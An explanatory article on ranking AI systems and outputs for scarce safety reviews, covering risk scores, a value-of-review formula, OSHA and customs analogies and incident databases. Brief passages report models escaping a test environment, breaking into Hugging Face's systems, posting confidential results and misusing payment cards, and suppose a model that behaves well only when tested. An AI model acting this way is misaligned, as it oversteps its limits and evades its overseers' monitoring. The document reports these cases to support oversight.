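# Choosing Which AI Systems and Outputs Get Costly Safety Review: Risk Scores, Thresholds and Bias

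## Why safety reviews are rationed and what a risk score is for

Risk-based selection uses easily gathered information about many cases to decide which few get a thorough examination. AI safety needs it because a thorough evaluation takes experts days or weeks, and there are far too many AI systems in use, and far too many texts and actions produced by them, to evaluate each one that way. Evaluators, regulators and developers can learn basic facts about every system, such as who built it, which tools it can operate and how many people use it, but they can study only a few in depth. A risk score is one way to choose those few systematically.

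Customs targeting is among the longest-running large systems of this kind. Officers cannot open every container, so they score shipments using cargo manifests and other records and inspect a small share. A regulator with a register of AI systems is in much the same position, but relies on the developer's own statements instead of a manifest.

### Terms and a running example

A *case* is anything a reviewer might examine, such as a deployed AI system, an incident report, or a single output or transcript. A *full review* is an expensive examination, such as an expert evaluation or a human investigation, that looks for a *fault*, meaning a serious safety problem. The verdict of a full review is the best available answer, but it may be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, stresses in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model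 is safe* (2026) that it is hard to be sure results hold outside the settings tested. The *review budget* is the number of full reviews, or the staff time or money for them, available in a given period.

Suppose a regulator has a list of 1,000 deployed systems. One full review takes 20 staff-days and the regulator has 1,000 staff-days a year, so it can do 50 reviews a year and would need 20 years to review the whole list. Suppose also that 40 of the systems have a fault, though in practice nobody would know that number in advance. The *base rate*, the share of all cases with a fault, is then 4%.

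If the regulator picks its 50 systems at random, each faulty system has a 5% chance of being picked, and the expected number of faults found is 40 × 0.05 = 2. The *hit rate*, the share of reviewed cases in which a fault turns up, is then 2 out of 50, or 4%. The *capture rate*, the share of all faults that are in the reviewed cases, is 2 out of 40, or 5%. On average, random selection gives a hit rate equal to the base rate and a capture rate equal to the share of the list that is reviewed. Individual years vary, and in about one year in eight a random draw of 50 would contain no faulty systems.

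A *risk score* is a number that the regulator computes from information that is easy to collect and uses to rank cases. Suppose the 50 highest-scoring systems contain 12 of the 40 faults. The same 1,000 staff-days then yield a hit rate of 24% and a capture rate of 30%, both six times what random selection would give on average. Reviewers still have to find the faults, and 28 faulty systems remain in use. Even with a perfect ranking, ten of the 50 reviews would find no fault. The two rates rise and fall together while the number of reviews stays at 50, but they can move in opposite directions when that number changes. For example, ten reviews that each found a fault would have a hit rate of 100% but a capture rate of only 25%.

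### What a thorough evaluation costs

Twenty staff-days is, if anything, a modest allowance. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Those are days for a team, so three evaluators would use at least 60 staff-days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and narrowed its work to fit, but got only four. By contrast, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is roughly 500 staff-days, half the yearly budget in the example, although the pilot covers training and internal use as well as finished models.

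Some of this scarcity comes from limited access to models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some evaluators said they had days with a model where they used to have weeks, and that testers often shared a single connection with a usage cap, which they soon hit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR, said both problems arise because companies give access voluntarily and evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. A legal right to test could give evaluators more time with each model, but it would do less to increase the number of evaluators, which one estimate in the NPR report put at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

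Testing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with tools) can be expensive, especially when tests are repeated. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 task attempts by agents, across 9 models and 9 sets of tests, for about $40,000. That is less than $2 an attempt, or about $500 for one model on one set. But a single run is weak evidence. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the AI model and data hosting site Hugging Face, cites a customer-service test on which performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the measure was consistency over eight runs. Running everything eight times would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000. On PaperBench, a test in which an agent must replicate twenty research papers, one evaluation of one agent costs about $9,500. Researchers have cut the computation for fixed question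 sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models, but the best comparable reduction for agents is a factor of 2 to 3.5.

These dollar figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives about $46,000 for 242 complete runs, but this is not independent confirmation, because the figure comes from the same leaderboard's cost records after its operators had added more runs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run from the text the model had processed and got $41.76, compared with the published $489.29. The difference came from the accounting for text that the provider had already stored.

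Building a test can cost far more than running it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether models can break in unaided. OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two successful models, cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cyber test would require his firm to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Running costs are rising too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that the usual caps on an agent's computation understate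 what it can do, so a thorough test has to let it run for longer.

Running costs alone may determine what a university group or a newspaper can examine. A regulator seems more limited by skilled staff time, access and usable tests, so the example counts staff-days rather than dollars.

### Why not review everything lightly?

The regulator could avoid choosing among the 1,000 systems by spending one staff-day on each. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) simulates what happens when evaluators lack the resources for their hardest tests, and the simulation gives a reason to be wary of this approach.

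The model starts from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Bova projects that length from 2025 to 2030 in three-month steps, with a doubling about every seven months. In the same data, each doubling of task length also appears to double the cost of the test. The cost is proportional to 2^(x/d), where x is the base-2 logarithm of the human time in seconds and d is close to 1. A "gold standard" evaluation covers the full range of tasks from those the system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. When the budget is too small for the full range, the simulated evaluator drops the hardest tasks first. Because cost doubles with task length, the last doubling in the range takes roughly half the money, so halving the budget removes about one doubling from the top.

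Bova then asks when the evaluator would notice that a system had crossed a danger threshold, set at tasks of 2^20 seconds of human work (about 12 days). The answer depends on how the evaluator scores the results. One method adds up success rates, giving more weight to harder levels, which extends the common practice of setting a threshold as a percentage of tasks solved. Under a tight budget, this score crosses the threshold late, and in a growing share of simulations it never crosses it within the period. The other method, which METR uses, fits an S-shaped curve to success against task length and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. This method showed no such lag, even under large budget cuts.

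The simulation probably makes the second method look better than it would with real systems, which are less regular. The simulated systems all follow the kind of curve that the method fits, with one fixed slope. The warning about the first method seems more reliable. If evaluators drop the difficult tests but keep the old pass mark, they can miss a dangerous ability. A one-day check of every system would carry that risk across the whole list, though its results could still inform the score.

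### When the law allows a demanding review

A regulator also has to justify the burden it imposes. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues divide proportionality into three conditions and apply them to AI testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). Several of them work at the European AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

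An evaluation must first be suitable, meaning that it yields a minimum of real information about the risk in question. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, address the specific risk, and follow sound measurement practice. It must also be necessary, so if another evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome, the regulator should ask for that one. The burden includes the money and staff needed to develop and run the test, and any intrusion into the provider's business or the sensitive parts of its model. Finally, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit, given the risk the model poses and the provider's capacity.

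Their worked example concerns a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is a cheap test that shows the model the code segments containing planted flaws. A model that fails even with that much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but success is only weak evidence of real danger. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up, and CyberGym covers more flaws but appears to cost the most. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others only if signs of higher risk appear.

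Mougan and colleagues address which evaluation to require of a provider, which is a different question from which of 1,000 systems to examine. But both questions arise at the start of the process, when nobody has yet estimated the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest that early indicators such as training data, development techniques and the number of potential users could guide the choice at that stage. A risk score combines such facts and gives the regulator a stated reason for placing the burden on one provider and not another. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the law needs some classification by risk unless every system receives regulatory intervention. It also rejects the idea that expected risk alone explains the Act's categories, so a high score would not be a sufficient legal ground for review, and a statute can set its own triggers whatever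 the score. Mougan and colleagues concede that no settled method exists for weighing information against burden, and they leave the final step to informed judgement.

### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

The same terms cover two rather different jobs. In one, a regulator ranks hundreds or thousands of deployed systems, mostly from what developers declare, and each review takes weeks. Each case is the whole product, including its safeguards, tools and users, so a test of the model alone may not describe it. For example, AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

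A developer ranking outputs may have millions of cases and often has to decide quickly. The readily available information is the text itself. Faults are also much rarer among outputs than among systems. A serious fault may show in only one in 100,000 of a system's transcripts, so 4% of systems could be faulty while almost every transcript is harmless.

People's time to read outputs is also limited. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports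 were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Automated reading can still find problems that a summary score hides. Kapoor and Stroebl used language models to search their logs and found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

### Models that are not on the list

A list of deployed systems leaves out models that a company is still training or testing. The models in the Hugging Face break-in were internal versions unavailable to the public. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes a second case from the same month, in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for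 harm." Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The regulator's capture rate in the example therefore describes only the 1,000 systems on its list. If unreleased models contained ten more faults, the 12 faults found would still be 30% of those on the list but only 24% of the true total, and improving the score would not reveal the difference. The remedy is to add training runs and internal deployments to the list, which requires someone with access to them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin such work. Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they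 speak to. Those terms leave the developer some control over which cases outside reviewers can examine, before anyone has ranked them.

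## Deciding what the ranking should maximise

In the running example, the score raised the number of faulty systems found from 2 to 12. But finding a fault prevents harm only if somebody acts on it and the action works. A regulator that ranks systems only by the probability of a fault may spend its year confirming problems that nobody corrects, while skipping systems where a short review would have led to a repair. The regulator therefore has to decide what the ranking should maximise before it builds a score.

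### Building the formula

A reasonable aim is to prevent as much harm as possible per staff-day. A case's expected harm is the probability that it has a fault multiplied by the fault's *severity*, the harm it would do if left in place. A ranking that ignores severity can badly misdirect reviews. For example, US tax auditors who favour easily proved errors end up auditing many low-income filers, from whom they can recover little money (Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024).

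The next term is the chance that a review leads to a fix, given that the fault exists. For that to happen, reviewers must find the fault, and the developer must have a remedy and apply it. The fix counts only if the developer would not have made it without the review. If reviewers find 80% of such faults, developers correct half of those, and a quarter of the corrections would have happened anyway, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3.

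Dividing by the cost of the review gives the *value of review*:

value of review = (probability of a fault × severity × chance of a fix) ÷ cost

Suppose system X has a fault with probability 0.6, a severity of 10 and a 0.1 chance of a fix, and its review takes 20 staff-days. The review would prevent 0.6 units of harm on average, or 0.03 per staff-day. System Y has a fault with probability 0.3, the same severity and a 0.8 chance of a fix, and its review takes 10 staff-days. Reviewing Y would prevent 2.4 units on average, or 0.24 per staff-day. X is twice as likely to be faulty but takes twice as long to review, so those differences cancel, and the eightfold gap comes entirely from the chance of a fix. In the 20 staff-days that X needs, the regulator could review Y and another system like it and prevent 4.8 units of harm on average.

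This objective can conflict with the capture rate. Suppose the 50 systems most likely to be faulty contain 12 faults, each with a 0.25 chance of being fixed, so the regulator can expect three fixes. Another 50 systems contain only nine faults, but each has a 0.6 chance of being fixed, so the regulator can expect 5.4 fixes. Reviewing the second set instead lowers the capture rate from 30% to 22.5%, but prevents almost twice as much harm if the faults are equally severe.

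In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the same four terms to rank language model answers for checking. They say the product can be read as expected benefit only if the probabilities match actual frequencies, the other scales have real magnitudes, and the losses add up. Many risk registers fail the second condition because their severity grades, from 1 to 5, don't imply that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. The losses don't add up when two systems run on the same underlying model. Reviewing one may fix the fault in both, making the other review worth much less, so the regulator should recalculate as results come in.

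### When sorting is only an approximation

If every review takes the same staff time, the regulator gets the best total by ranking cases by value of review and working down the list until the time runs out. When reviews take different amounts of time, ranking by value per staff-day can miss the best total, because half a review is usually worth little. Suppose 20 staff-days remain. Reviewing Y takes 10 days and prevents 2.4 units of harm, or 0.24 per day. Reviewing a third system, Z, takes all 20 days and prevents 4 units, or 0.20 per day. The regulator would review Y first and have too few days left for Z, even though reviewing Z alone would prevent more harm.

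Choosing the best combination under a fixed budget is called a *knapsack problem*, after the task of packing the most valuable set of objects into a bag of limited size. As Park and colleagues note, sorting by the ratio only approximates the solution. The approximation is usually good, because its total falls short of the best possible by less than the value of the first case that does not fit. That loss is small when the budget covers about 50 reviews, but it could be large if one candidate were a four-month embedded assessment taking 500 staff-days. A computer can solve the exact problem for 1,000 cases and 1,000 staff-days almost instantly, so the regulator can avoid this loss, though errors in the four estimates are likely to matter more.

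### A test on wrong answers

The most direct evidence from AI is about outputs. Park and colleagues built 720 answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and the other of scientific claims with supporting evidence. Half were wrong, with errors of five known types, and half were correct and written in a matching style. The simulated review budget covered 144 answers, or 20%.

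The researchers compared two ways of filling those 144 places. One ranked answers by their estimated risk of being wrong. The other multiplied that estimate by the assumed fixability and severity of the type of error the answer seemed to contain. Every review cost the same. The results are averages over 32 runs.

The two rankings did almost equally well on the usual measure, the share of wrong answers left unreviewed, which was 60.5% for the risk ranking and 60.0% for the value ranking. The lowest possible share was 60.0%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. The researchers then measured the share of wrong answers that would remain after reviewers corrected those they could correct from the available evidence. That share was 88.1% under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the value ranking, because only about 43 of the wrong answers chosen by risk were correctable,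 compared with about 102 of those chosen by value. Random selection would have left 91.1%, only slightly more than the risk ranking.

The assumptions behind the value ranking explain much of what it selected. The last column comes from a single run.

| Type of error | Wrong answers | Assumed fixability | Assumed severity | Product | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
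| Unsupported addition | 60 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Mismatched conclusion | 120 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 60 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

An altered number is the least severe kind of error but the easiest to correct, so the value ranking places it above a mismatched conclusion that is three times as severe. This raised severity-weighted exposure, the share of total error severity left in unreviewed answers, from 54.9% under the risk ranking to 66.8% under the value ranking. In a smaller pilot with 200 answers, where a language model estimated the risk, multiplying risk by fixability and severity instead lowered this exposure from 68.8% to 64.3%.

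The benchmark also favours the value ranking in some ways. The researchers planted the errors themselves, and fixed rules, not human reviewers, determined which ones were repairable. These rules are separate from the ranking's fixability assumptions, but both depend on the type of error, so the assumptions were a good guide to what would count as a repair. The result is also sensitive to these assumptions. Raising them by a fixed 0.2 removed the value ranking's advantage, leaving 88.8% of wrong answers after repair compared with 88.1% for the risk ranking. This is probably because the increase moves mismatched conclusions, which the rules treat as never repairable, above altered numbers in the ranking. With random changes of up to 0.2, the value ranking still won in 94.3% of trials.

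The experiment shows that two rankings can find the same number of faults but lead to very different numbers of repairs. We can't tell from it how large the difference would be with real answers and reviewers. It is even less informative about deployed systems, because nobody has a comparable table of fixability for them.

### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best comparison based on real inspections with measured effects comes from outside AI. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studies an OSHA programme that aimed inspections at workplaces with high injury rates and chose some of those workplaces by lottery, which makes the effects of inspection easier to measure.

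Each year OSHA used injury reports to make a list of about 3,500 workplaces with the highest injury rates and another of about 7,000 with the next highest. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software picked a random subset. The online appendix by Johnson and colleagues describes 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010 that went through this lottery, 6,977 of which led to an inspection. Comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They valued this at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

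They then estimated how many serious injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently. On a random half of the lottery data, they trained one model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. They used the other half to estimate the results, and repeated the process with 250 random splits. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist, choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many injuries as the actual programme, and choosing those with the largest predicted effect would have prevented 2.2 times as many. A much simpler rule, choosing the workplaces with the most injuries in past years, would have prevented 1.9 times as many.

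Ranking by predicted effect therefore gained very little over ranking by predicted injuries. In a separate check on the lists from 2007 to 2010, it gained nothing. Assignment to inspection prevented 0.79 or 0.97 injuries a year among workplaces chosen by predicted injuries, depending on the years used to train the model, compared with 0.59 or 0.66 among those chosen by predicted effect. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

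One possible reason is that inspections reduce injuries by a roughly similar percentage at many workplaces. If each inspection cuts injuries by about 9%, it prevents the most injuries at the workplaces that have the most, so both rankings select much the same places. The chance of a fix in the formula then hardly varies, and leaving it out makes the ranking only slightly worse. The alternative rules may also have improved on OSHA's own list partly because they counted injuries, which gives more weight to large sites, whereas OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers. An AI regulator could make the same correction by including the number of users in severity. OSHA's selection criteria in May 2025 still relied mainly on the injury rates that workplaces reported, according to Claims Journal (2025).

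The estimated benefit of an inspection is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports the researchers' pre-specified analysis. Inspected workplaces had 4% fewer injuries, or 0.8 fewer per inspection, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is probably too low because it does not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected within three years. Even without that adjustment, preventing 0.8 injuries would be worth about 12 times the $3,400 cost of an inspection, using the researchers' estimate of about $53,500 per serious injury.

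The formula also leaves out any effect on cases that nobody reviews. A workplace or an AI developer might improve simply because it could be inspected. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect among workplaces just above OSHA's cutoff, which were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. The workplaces above the cutoff that were not inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards. But OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list, so the threat may have been too obscure to change their behaviour.

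### Can anyone predict the effect of a review?

OSHA could learn what its inspections achieved because it used a lottery, carried out thousands of inspections, and had injury records from the workplaces it did not visit. A regulator that does 50 AI reviews a year could also choose some of them by lot, but it would need to know what harm the unreviewed systems caused, and it would take many years to complete even a tenth as many reviews as OSHA did inspections.

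Social programmes face a similar choice between helping the people at highest risk and helping those who would benefit most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares the two approaches using data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. People at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but with so much variation that the evidence was weak. Using only the trials' actual data, targeting by predicted benefit clearly beat targeting by risk only in the school trial. Sharma and Wilder then gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate a much better predictor, and targeting by predicted benefit won in all five.

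For AI review, the harm that a review prevents is a better objective than risk, but ranking by a poor estimate of that harm may be no better than ranking by risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that an intervention's effects are much harder to estimate than baseline risk, and that past data alone cannot show whether the estimates were right.

Ranking by risk sometimes does worse than having no ranking. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) reports a field experiment on reminders to renew financial aid, involving more than 53,000 college students. Targeting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and targeting those with a middling chance of renewing worked best. The researchers estimated that reminding half the students, chosen by their preferred rule, would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. The same pattern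 might hold among AI developers. Some would fix a fault without any review and some would ignore the findings, so a review would make the most difference to those in between.

Until better data exist, a regulator could sort cases into three broad classes of fixability, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and let fixability change the ranking only where the difference is large. Even fairly large errors in the estimates would not reverse the eightfold gap between X and Y. They could reverse a gap of 20%, so in that case the regulator might as well rank by probability, severity and cost alone.

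### Grave faults that nobody can yet fix

An obvious objection to the formula is that it can put the worst dangers at the bottom of the list. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a system has learned to behave well only when it is being tested. The severity is 100, a review takes 60 staff-days, and the chance of a fix is only 0.02 because no reliable remedy exists. The expected harm is 30 units, five times that of X, but the value of review is 0.3 × 100 × 0.02 ÷ 60 = 0.01, a third of X's. If the chance of a fix were zero, the system would never get a review, however severe the harm. The same thing happened on a small scale in Park and colleagues' benchmark, where every answer with a distorted scope stayed below the cutoff.

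The formula gives this result because it counts repair as the only useful outcome. A review can also lead a regulator or developer to withdraw the system, or to restrict who may use it and which tools it can operate. The formula should therefore use the expected share of the harm that any response would remove, instead of the chance of a fix. Suppose a review that finds the fault has a 25% chance of leading to withdrawal, which removes all the harm, and a 40% chance of leading to restrictions that remove half of it. The expected share is then 0.25 + (0.40 × 0.5) = 0.45, and the value of review rises from 0.01 to 0.225, close to Y's 0.24. Withdrawal also deprives people of a useful product, and the regulator should subtract that loss from the harm prevented.

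Park and colleagues' figures show how much the choice of ranking depends on what reviewers can do about a wrong answer. Their measure of exposure after repair does not count a wrong answer as dealt with if it is suppressed or passed to someone else. If reviewers could withhold every wrong answer they found, repairability would no longer matter, and the relevant figure would be the severity-weighted one, on which the risk ranking did better. A regulator that can order a system off the market should therefore give less weight to whether a fault can be technically fixed than one that can only publish advice.

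Reviews also produce knowledge. Studying a fault that has no remedy may show how it arises, or give other developers a way to test for it. Because this benefit goes mainly to other systems, it should be a separate amount in the formula, added to the harm prevented. It is very hard to estimate, and anyone who wants a particular review can claim that it will be instructive. The first few reviews of a new kind of fault probably teach far more than the twentieth. A fixed share of the budget, perhaps five of the 50 reviews, could be reserved for the cases with the greatest expected harm, regardless of fixability. This would limit how far speculative claims about knowledge can displace reviews that are more likely to be beneficial, though no study supports that exact number.

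*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* also argues that there can be strong ethical reasons to put those at highest risk first even when others would gain more. Sharma and Wilder found that, where targeting by effect worked at all, a policymaker would usually have to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th before targeting by risk became the better choice. The ethical argument applies only partly to AI, because a social programme helps the person at high risk, whereas a safety review examines a product to protect its users and other people. A regulator that wants to favour the most vulnerable can give harm to them more weight in the severity term.

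If the regulator estimates the chance of a fix from a developer's record of acting on past findings, a developer that ignores every finding will rank lower for review. The regulator can avoid rewarding this by basing the estimate on which fixes it can compel.

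## Collecting the inputs and building the score

The value of a review depends partly on the probability that a system has a fault, so the regulator must estimate that probability for all 1,000 systems before it chooses 50. Three kinds of information can help. *Declared data* are what a developer or deployer states about a system, such as its tools and its number of users. *Incident records* describe harm that AI systems have already caused or nearly caused. *Threat information* is reports of what attackers or other misusers are doing or planning now. US customs uses the same three kinds to decide which cargo to examine, and auditors have described its method in some detail.

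### How US customs scores a shipment

Two audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, explain how Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scores sea cargo: *Supply Chain Security* (2012) and *Supply Chain Security* (2015).

The data arrive in stages. Shipping companies must send CBP the cargo manifest 24 hours before loading at the foreign port. Importers supply ten more items, such as the country of origin, by the same deadline. Shipping companies also send a plan of where each container sits on the ship and messages that track each container's movements. The entry documents that CBP uses to charge duties come last, sometimes several days after the cargo has arrived.

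CBP's computer system checks each shipment against a set of weighted rules and adds up the weights of the rules that the shipment triggers. Some rules check for possible matches between the companies involved and known terrorists or past offenders. Others check the declaration, for example whether it includes the required addresses. Invalid information makes a high score more likely, while membership of CBP's trusted-shipper programme makes a low one more likely. The total puts the shipment in a low, medium or high risk class.

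CBP updates its two kinds of rules at different speeds. *Strategic* rules cover general threats and relationships among data items, and CBP tests them repeatedly before using them. *Tactical* rules are based on specific intelligence and usually look for particular entries in particular fields. CBP can generally update them in time to act on that intelligence. Strategic changes can take years. The government published the regulation requiring the extra importer data in November 2008, but CBP did not build those data into its scoring until early 2011. An AI regulator that adds a question to its form may wait similarly long before it knows how much weight to give the answers.

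CBP's system recalculates a shipment's score whenever the data change. An entry document can lower the score by confirming that the company is a trusted shipper, or it can raise a score that was low. GAO looked into 40 shipments that CBP's records listed as high risk but as neither examined nor excused from examination. For 16 of them, the score was below the high-risk threshold on arrival or crossed it only afterwards. A regulator should therefore keep every score with its date and the data behind it. Otherwise, an AI system that became risky after an update will look like one that staff overlooked.

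A cargo manifest describes a single voyage, so a shipment's risk score can be final by the time it arrives. An AI system keeps changing while it is in use, so developers have to report changes as they make them for the regulator to keep its score up to date.

### Declared data

These fields are likely to be useful for most systems:

| Field | What it tells the regulator | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
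| Training compute | Roughly how capable the model may be | Model developer |
| Tools | What the system can affect, such as files or payments | Bill of materials, deployer |
| Permissions | What it can do without a person's approval | Deployer |
| Number of users | How many people a fault could harm | Deployer |
| Domain | How serious a typical error would be | Registry or company inventory |
| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and approval steps are in place | Model card, bill of materials |
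| Changes since the last evaluation | Whether the old results still apply | Comparison of dated records |

Each field should affect the formula through the right term. If the number of users already counts towards severity and the regulator also lets it raise the probability of a fault, the score will count popularity twice.

A model card is a developer's description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. It usually covers the model alone, so it may not show what a particular customer has connected the model to. Companies' internal inventories of their AI uses come closer to showing this, but *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) points out that organisations often need to keep much of this documentation confidential for competitive, legal or security reasons. A regulator with legal powers could demand the missing parts, while an outside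 evaluator would have to work with what the company is willing to disclose.

A newer source is the bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for AI systems' bills of materials, which add to the existing ones for ordinary software. OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance* lists seven groups of entries: the bill's own metadata, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, system properties and performance. The guidance is voluntary but could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

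If the bill of materials is machine-readable, a computer can compare this year's version with the one from the last evaluation and list the differences. When someone finds a flaw in a component, the regulator can also look up every system that contains it. A list of components would not normally show how many people use a system, so the deployer would still have to provide that number.

Some developers will leave fields blank. Customs raises the score in such cases, but whether an AI regulator should do the same depends on what a blank means. If the law requires an answer, careful developers will mostly give one, so a blank is a bad sign, and scoring it as harmless would reward developers for disclosing less. If the question is optional, a blank may mean little, and the regulator can treat the answer as unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a database of failures by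 AI agents, takes this approach. It marks unsupported fields as missing and does not treat a missing link to a known attack or software flaw as evidence that there was none.

### Incident records

The best-known public collections define their subject differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which a nonprofit runs with help from public submissions, includes alleged harms and near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates *incidents*, in which AI led to harm, from *hazards*, in which it could plausibly lead to harm. A third collection, AIAAIC, also covers controversies.

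The databases differ in size too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. By late September 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 18,000 incidents and hazards combined. The gap probably reflects differences in collection methods more than differences in harm, because the OECD processes news articles automatically while human editors prepare the AIID's entries.

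An AIID entry typically has a number, a title, the date of the event, the alleged deployer, the system involved, the people harmed and links to reports. An OECD entry can also give the system's task and level of autonomy, with an AI-generated explanation of the entry's label. For example, one entry about autonomous agents is labeled a hazard because the article described only a warning, not actual harm.

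AI incident databases lack much of what a reviewer would want. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they are missing activity logs, system details and information about tools, because they rely on public reports and voluntary submissions. According to *Time*, even the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a scam spreads on Facebook, for instance, reports name Meta but rarely identify the tool that produced the fake video.

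A regulator may also receive reports that the public never sees. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws that require them. The EU AI Act gives providers 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. It doesn't cover near misses, but California's law on frontier models covers some events that precede any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Such early reports could be especially valuable for scoring, because they arrive while a review can still prevent the harm.

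### Linking an incident to a system

Kornilova and colleagues call searching for incidents by vendor or model name the least reliable method, though it is the obvious one. For a widely used model, the search returns incidents from many unrelated applications, and most have no bearing on a particular deployment. It also misses incidents in which a different model did the same job and failed in a way that could happen again. Customs has a similar problem with names, since a shipper may match an entry on a terrorist watch list but turn out to be someone else.

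Kornilova and colleagues describe an alternative from Trustible, a company that sponsors the AIID. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's purpose, worded as if written before the system went into use. It does the same for each system in a company's inventory. Software then converts the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the closest pairs. An incident in which a coding assistant reproduced unlicensed code can therefore match another company's coding assistant.

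The article gives no accuracy figures, and the language model may misstate a system's purpose, so a person should confirm each match before it raises a score. Searching by component still makes sense for security flaws, since a flaw in code exists wherever that code is used. For other failures, searching by purpose seems better.

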